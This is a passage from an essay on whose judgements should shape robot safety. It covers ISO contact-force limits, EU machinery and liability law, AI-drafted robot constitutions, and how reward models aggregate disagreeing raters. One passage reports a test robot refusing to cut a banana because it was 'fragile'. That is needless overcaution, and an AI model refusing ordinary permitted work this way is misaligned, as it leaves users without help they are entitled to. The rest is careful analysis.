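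Lee and colleagues would be right if the reward models that did best on recordings also produced the policies raters liked best, with few unconfirmed points under all three methods. If equally accurate reward models led to very different policies, or the unconfirmed share kept growing, developers would need to budget for raters throughout training. The raters' notes on successful rollouts would record whether the robot got rougher as its score went up, which the simulators can't do.

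## Whose judgement decides what is safe?

A robot trained on people's judgements takes on those people's priorities, and most people who rate robots will never have to work or live beside them. Lin and colleagues took all their peeling labels from one expert, and say they aimed at one fixed idea of quality instead of modelling differences between users. That is reasonable for peeling potatoes, but it is harder to defend when an expert decides how far a robot should keep a knife from a child, because the risk falls on the child rather than the expert.

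### Who judges now

Tian and colleagues relied on laboratory evaluators' scores but argue that future benchmarks should reflect what matters to real stakeholders. Evaluators' judgements can differ from stakeholders' because an evaluator picks the task, knows what the arm is about to attempt and expects it to do odd things. The operators in the takeover studies can also stop the arm. A visitor to the kitchen, a patient in bed or a colleague at the next bench has none of these advantages.

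Two other projects handled disagreement more openly. In *Context Matters*, the study behind calibrated features, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) let each participant teach a separate model. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) asked people whether instructions to a robot were undesirable and combined their answers by vote.

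| Study | Who judged | What happened to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | One expert | Could not arise |
| RAPL, hardware tests | One user | Could not arise |
| Tian and colleagues | Laboratory evaluators, one per set of rollouts | Could not show up, as nobody scored a set twice |
| Sermanet and colleagues | Voters, who produced 1,140 labels | Removed by the vote |
| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | 12 people, one model each | Reported, and kept in the models |
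| CoRe | A vision-language model | No people took part |

In the studies with dozens of participants, such as those on corrections and perceived safety, researchers mostly wanted to learn about people and didn't train a robot on the answers.

Using a vision-language model to judge safety is cheaper than using people, but not yet reliable. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,632 tasks about physical hazards. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the complete decision right in 56.1% of tasks based on a single scene and 61.5% of those that unfolded over time. An earlier test from Google DeepMind, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), includes videos of accidents in which models must identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, that test showed that models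 understand danger better in text than in video, and that none reasons adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body. Smaller models that run on the robot also did worse than large ones in the cloud, which matters because a robot can't always wait for the cloud before it moves.

### Who has a claim to decide

A user's claim to decide what is safe is strongest at home. Users know which glasses are heirlooms and how much noise they can stand. Their wishes also differ, as with the varied instructions about knives and stoves in the calibrated-features study, so a robot that followed the average of everyone's wishes would suit few households well. But users also accept risks for people who didn't ask for a robot. For example, someone who turns up the speed to get dinner on the table accepts a risk on behalf of the guest whose chair the arm swings past.

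That guest could reply that the person at risk should decide, because they feel the contact and know whether they are frightened, whereas an onlooker has to guess. In the medical evacuation study, the people the robot carried rated it less safe than bystanders did. But people at risk can also misjudge the danger, and giving each of them a veto would let one nervous visitor stop a robot that a disabled resident relies on. Some people at risk can't state a view. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that small children may need dedicated representatives. A parent is the obvious choice, but may have a conflict of interest if they are also the user who wants dinner sooner.

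Safety engineers know about harms that lay raters would not think of, and they know to test a motion often enough to catch a rare collision. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, gives some indirect evidence that specialist knowledge matters. It cites a benchmark set in scientific laboratories, on which the safety performance of general AI models fell by an average of 32.0% in high-risk situations such as handling chemical reagents. The benchmark tested models, not people, but lay raters would presumably miss many of the same hazards. Engineering knowledge can establish how likely an injury is, but not how many injuries are acceptable in exchange for a faster robot.

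This last question is the best reason to ask the public. Societies don't let individual drivers set the speed limit, because other people use the road. Conitzer and colleagues describe several ways to consult everyone a system affects, including a representative sample such as a citizens' assembly, elected representatives, and votes that people can delegate. But most of the public will never live in a care home with a lifting robot, and a majority could vote for risks that fall on the residents.

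A standards body's rules exist before the robot is sold and apply to every manufacturer, and compliance can be checked with an instrument. But its committees tend to be slow, and companies can more easily afford to attend them than patients can. Industrial robots already have such rules for contact with people, and the history of those rules helps show which safety questions measurement can settle.

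### How hard a robot may press

ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, sets limits on contact between people and industrial robots that share a workspace. Its pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a small blunt probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and increased the pressure until it began to hurt.

The specification then sets the limit for each place at the 75th percentile of the recorded values. Read literally, this means that about three quarters of the volunteers were already in pain at the permitted pressure. The 25th percentile would have protected three quarters of them. The committee had to use its own judgement to choose the percentile, because an experiment can only measure the distribution.

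The specification also limits total force. A robot may press on a trapped hand with up to 140 newtons and on the face with up to 65. For a brief knock, where the person can recoil, most of the limits double, but those for the face and skull do not. Designers are also expected to prevent contact with the head wherever they reasonably can. By this standard, the 200-newton contact rule in SafeVLA-Bench, whose scenes contain no people, would be too lenient for a trapped hand.

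Pain measurements made with a blunt probe give little information about injuries from a knife. Ten newtons spread over a square centimetre of fingertip is a light press. The same force on an edge that touches a hundredth of that area produces 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, more than three times the limit for a fingertip, and the injury would be a cut, which the pain experiments didn't study. The limits also leave out heat, fear and the fall that may follow a harmless push. Because the volunteers were healthy adults, the figures don't show what a child, a frail patient or someone with a nerve condition could tolerate.

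The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated ISO/TS 15066. It also refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because the danger depends on the whole task. An arm that is safe with a sponge may not be safe with a carving knife. But the standard excludes consumer products, so it doesn't apply to a robot that sets a family's table.

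The closest standard for homes is ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots and first appeared in 2014, well before anyone trained a VLA. Cutting the power to a humanoid makes it fall over, a hazard that a bolted-down arm doesn't have. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively, but it is also meant for workplaces.

### What the law gives a bystander

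European machinery law already requires manufacturers to protect anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone, whether or not they bought, operate or like the robot. The law calls such people "exposed persons". The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, adds two relevant points.

One legal requirement is that manufacturers take account of the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. A robot that frightens people without touching them can therefore be a legal problem as well as a poor product, so ratings of perceived safety are useful even where they differ from measured danger.

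If a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, the manufacturer can't certify it alone and needs an outside body to assess it. The wording leaves it unclear whether this covers a network whose weights no longer change after sale. The rule's reach also depends on what the system does. A learned score that only ranks motions for neatness would probably fall outside the rule, but a learned contact detector that stops the arm would be much less likely to.

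Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, bystanders and anyone else harmed by a defective product can also seek compensation, including for medically recognised psychological damage. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The guest at the table therefore has rights to protection and compensation, but neither gives them a say in the comparisons used to teach the robot how fast to pass behind their chair.

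### Rules drafted from pictures and accidents

Standards give exact numbers for a few harms. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to cover far more by having AI models write the rules. They call a list of rules for a robot a constitution, and their collection of test questions ASIMOV.

A vision-language model takes an ordinary frame from a video of a robot or a person doing chores and proposes a dangerous change, such as a small child beside the robot. An image generator adds the change to the frame. The vision-language model then invents a situation to match the picture, writes instructions that would be good or bad in it, and drafts a rule against the bad ones. One picture with a chainsaw led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Software adds a rule to the list, called the constitution, only if the list doesn't already cover it and it causes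 no ethical conflict. A language model then looks for a case in which a rule gives the wrong answer and amends the rule to fit.

The team also took records of 338,265 injuries seen by American emergency departments in 2023 and had a model turn them into questions, for example about slicing carrots on a mandoline without the guard. It used these questions for testing and training, but the constitutions in the paper come entirely from rules generated from pictures. The injury records also describe people's accidents with knives, ladders and hot irons rather than accidents with robots. Nobody has yet shown what a constitution drawn from robot incidents would contain.

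On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 89.74% of the human labels without any rules and 94.67% with six generated rules. The set has 163 human labels, so the difference is at most about eight questions. Over the whole benchmark, the best constitution raised agreement from 83.6% to 87.7%, though the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. A two-rule text about what a good person would do, amended once, reached 88.8%. The headline figure of 84.3% averages the ordinary test with one in which the model is told to swap good and bad. Long, specific constitutions did much better on the swapped test, since a model can follow a rule such as staying inside a fence without any idea of goodness. These are old models, and a current one might gain less from rules.

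The collection has only 1,140 human labels for 2.9 million instructions, about one for every 2,600. The team describes desirability as subjective and says it may differ between people, but uses a vote to pick one answer. In a live test, the system refused to cut a banana because it was fragile, which is a mistake. It also refused to cut an egg because it was a living thing, but Sermanet and colleagues decline to call this a mistake because people disagree about it. They don't propose a universal constitution. They point out that a factory might want its robots to freeze when people come near, whereas a hospital robot has to work close to people.

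The generated rules are also vague where the standards are precise. For example, one rule tells the robot to move slowly and predictably near humans but doesn't give a speed. Google included a later test in this family, ASIMOV-Agentic, in the release of Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* accepts that this test is necessary, but argues that a test of a model can't certify a complete robot or determine what that robot may do at a particular site.

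### When seven people gain and three lose

Limits and rules still permit many motions, which the reward model has to rank. Suppose a robot carrying dishes can take a fast pass close behind people's chairs or a slow detour. Seven raters watch from elsewhere and would each gain 1 from the fast pass, because their food comes sooner. Three people sit in the chairs and would each lose 5. All ten compare the two motions and vote for the one that is better for themselves.

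The fast pass wins seven votes to three, which the Bradley-Terry model turns into a gap of about 0.85 in its favour, as with any 7–3 split. But the average change in welfare is

$$\frac{7 \times 1 + 3 \times (-5)}{10} = -0.8,$$

so the robot learns to do the thing that makes the group worse off. The votes can't reveal this. If the three people lost only 0.5 each, they would vote the same way, the gap would again be 0.85, and the average would be $+0.55$.

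Making the raters less decisive helps surprisingly little. Suppose each one follows the Bradley-Terry model, so that people with more at stake answer more consistently. The seven then choose the fast pass with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.731$ and the three with probability $\sigma(-5) \approx 0.007$. Overall the fast pass gets

$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.007 \approx 51.4\%$$

of the votes. If the three lost 50 instead of 5, it would get 51.2%. Ten times the harm moves the vote by a fifth of a percentage point, because nobody can vote against something more than every time.

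*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this problem in general. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as where the rater would be sitting. In its example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about a grant for poor students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This helps most users slightly but does much more harm to the few who need the grant.

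They prove that with unlimited comparisons and a free choice of score for each option, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others. This ranking matches average welfare when the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every option. It may not match when the variation affects only one option, such as the fast pass, the only motion that puts anyone at risk. They also show that no method can always recover the order of average welfare from such comparisons alone, however many there are.

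Borda counts have another weakness that matters for robots, which is that the result depends on which other rollouts happen to be in the dataset. Suppose this time that six of ten raters prefer the detour and four the fast pass, so the detour wins. If the dataset also contains a second, slightly jerkier recording of the fast pass, which everyone ranks just below the first, the original fast pass wins instead, by 14 points to 12, although no rater has changed their mind about it or the detour.

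| Rollout | Beats the detour | Beats the fast pass | Beats the jerky copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast pass | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Jerky copy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fast pass now ranks first, though nobody has changed their mind. Robot datasets contain many near-copies because one policy attempts the same task repeatedly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours. Someone must define closeness, however, and two rollouts that look alike on camera may differ in whether the arm touched a shoulder.

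Halpern and colleagues also report that when the reward has a restricted form, such as a weighted sum of fixed features, it can rank a motion above another that every rater preferred. The same weights apply to all comparisons, so fitting the many large differences can reverse a small one. The reward may therefore fail to reflect a danger that all raters agree on.

### Choosing how to combine the answers

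Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers already combine people's preferences by some rule and should choose that rule deliberately. They draw on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks each set of options, and a stated voting rule combines the rankings before they are used to train the reward model. In another, a model learns to predict each person's rating from facts about that person. The developer then simulates a representative population and combines the predicted ratings with a chosen formula. For a robot, the facts about each person could include whether they are within reach of its arm.

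The choice of formula decides the outcome in the dining room, even if the predicted ratings are perfect.

| Rule | Result for the fast pass | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons | +0.85 | Fast pass |
| Median rating | +1 | Fast pass |
| Average rating | −0.8 | Detour |
| Rating of the worst-off person | −5 | Detour |
| Votes of the three exposed people only | None in favour | Detour |

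Averaging ratings gives people who know how it works a reason to misreport. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 while two others give it 6. An honest rating produces an average of 5, but by claiming 0 the rater can pull it down to 4, closer to their real view. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda counts, and so pooled comparisons, also reward misreporting. The median resists this manipulation, and in the example it stays at 6 whatever the rater claims. But it can also ignore genuine complaints, as it does with the three in the table.

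A deeper objection to the average is that it treats one person's 5 as five times another person's 1. Nobody has a scale that measures both a fright at the table and a minute's wait for food. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that although ordinary preference learning gives too little weight to strong preferences, serving whoever has the most extreme ones could also be quite dangerous.

Weighting the votes avoids the need for ratings. In the example, each exposed person's vote would have to count for more than $7/3 \approx 2.3$ ordinary votes to change the result. Conitzer and colleagues think that equal votes, the norm in democracies, may not suit AI training, where some evaluators have more experience than others. They discuss weighting votes by expertise. The same reasoning would support weighting them by exposure, though someone would have to decide whether a person two metres away is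 exposed.

Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and looks for a policy whose behaviour does best in head-to-head votes against its strongest alternative. Halpern and colleagues show that it has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average welfare when each rater makes one comparison. It wouldn't help the three people in the chairs, because with two options and a 70% majority it always chooses the fast pass.

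When people disagree about what is safe, the best solution is sometimes to let each group have its own choice. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and eat in two groups. Two households can also train their robots differently, but this doesn't work for two people sharing a kitchen, because the same robot arm passes both of them.

All of these rules have faults. Conitzer and colleagues describe an election with 23 voters and three options in which three respectable voting methods produce three different winners. This is a fair objection to expecting social choice theory to deliver the correct reward, but it doesn't support current practice, in which developers also use a voting rule but seldom say which. Developers who reduce the votes to a majority label also discard the size of the majority, so the reward model is trained on a 7–3 split as if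 it were unanimous.

### Finding the split before choosing

Developers could at least find out where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of values for each option. In one version, each option has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that raters prefer A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

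where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range is a sign that something the model can't see is affecting the answers.

They tested the method on chatbot data that combined two sets of comparisons, one about helpfulness and one about avoiding harm. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A second version of the method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible values, initially did so for 32.1%. Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

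A robot that used the same pessimistic scoring would tend to avoid motions that divide its raters, which is desirable when it passes behind someone's chair. But the method also learns from comparisons, so it has the same limits. With only the fast pass and the detour to compare, a 70% vote fits a gap of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a gap of 5.2 with a spread of 10. Pessimistic scoring would also discourage a robot from helping someone bathe if enough raters felt uneasy watching.

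An even split of votes can mean that raters are indifferent or that they are strongly divided. Asking each rater more than one question is an easy way to tell which. If each rater answers the same question twice, indifferent raters will repeat their answer about half the time, while those with strong views will nearly always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of rater and how common each is. They also mention response time as a clue to how strongly someone feels. Robot datasets could support this kind of analysis if they recorded an anonymous label for each rater.

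### Which disagreements more data could end

There is little evidence so far on whether judgements of a robot's safety differ systematically by age, culture, disability or experience, though more data could answer the question. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues had 12 participants, aged 22 to 65 with an average age of 29, and splitting them in two by any trait would leave about six in each group. The medical evacuation study compared people by role, not by these traits. Conitzer and colleagues cite work that found strong variation between and within cultures, including the 2018 Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world judged whom a self-driving car should spare. That experiment used imagined dilemmas about who should die, so it is a poor guide to judgements such as how close a gripper may come to a wheelchair user's hand.

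Other disputes are also about facts. Two raters may disagree about a handover because only one of them noticed the hand, and a second camera would settle it. Researchers could find out whether 140 newtons bruises an eighty-year-old's wrist. They mostly can't do the same for children, because few ethics boards would let anyone press a probe into a child until it hurts, so somebody has to choose a safety margin to set the limit for children.

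People can also disagree about what is safe when they agree on the facts. Suppose everyone accepts that the fast pass saves four seconds and bumps someone once in a thousand trips. The cook may think the time saved is worth the risk and the person in the chair may not, and neither need be mistaken. Asking 1,000 raters instead of ten could show that 70% favour the fast pass, to within about three percentage points, but not that they are entitled to choose it for the others.

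Developers can separate disputes about facts from disputes about values by showing raters the measured forces and the rate of contact, then letting them judge again. They could treat any remaining disagreement as a difference in values. A user's preferences are a reasonable guide to how the robot folds that user's shirts, but a setting that shifts risk onto someone else needs that person's agreement or a limit that the user can't loosen.

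A patient may be frightened by a robot arm even if it reliably stops in time. Researchers can measure that fear, and the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to consider it. A reward model can apply a decision about how much slower the arm should then move, for frightened patients and for those who were never afraid, but it cannot make that decision.
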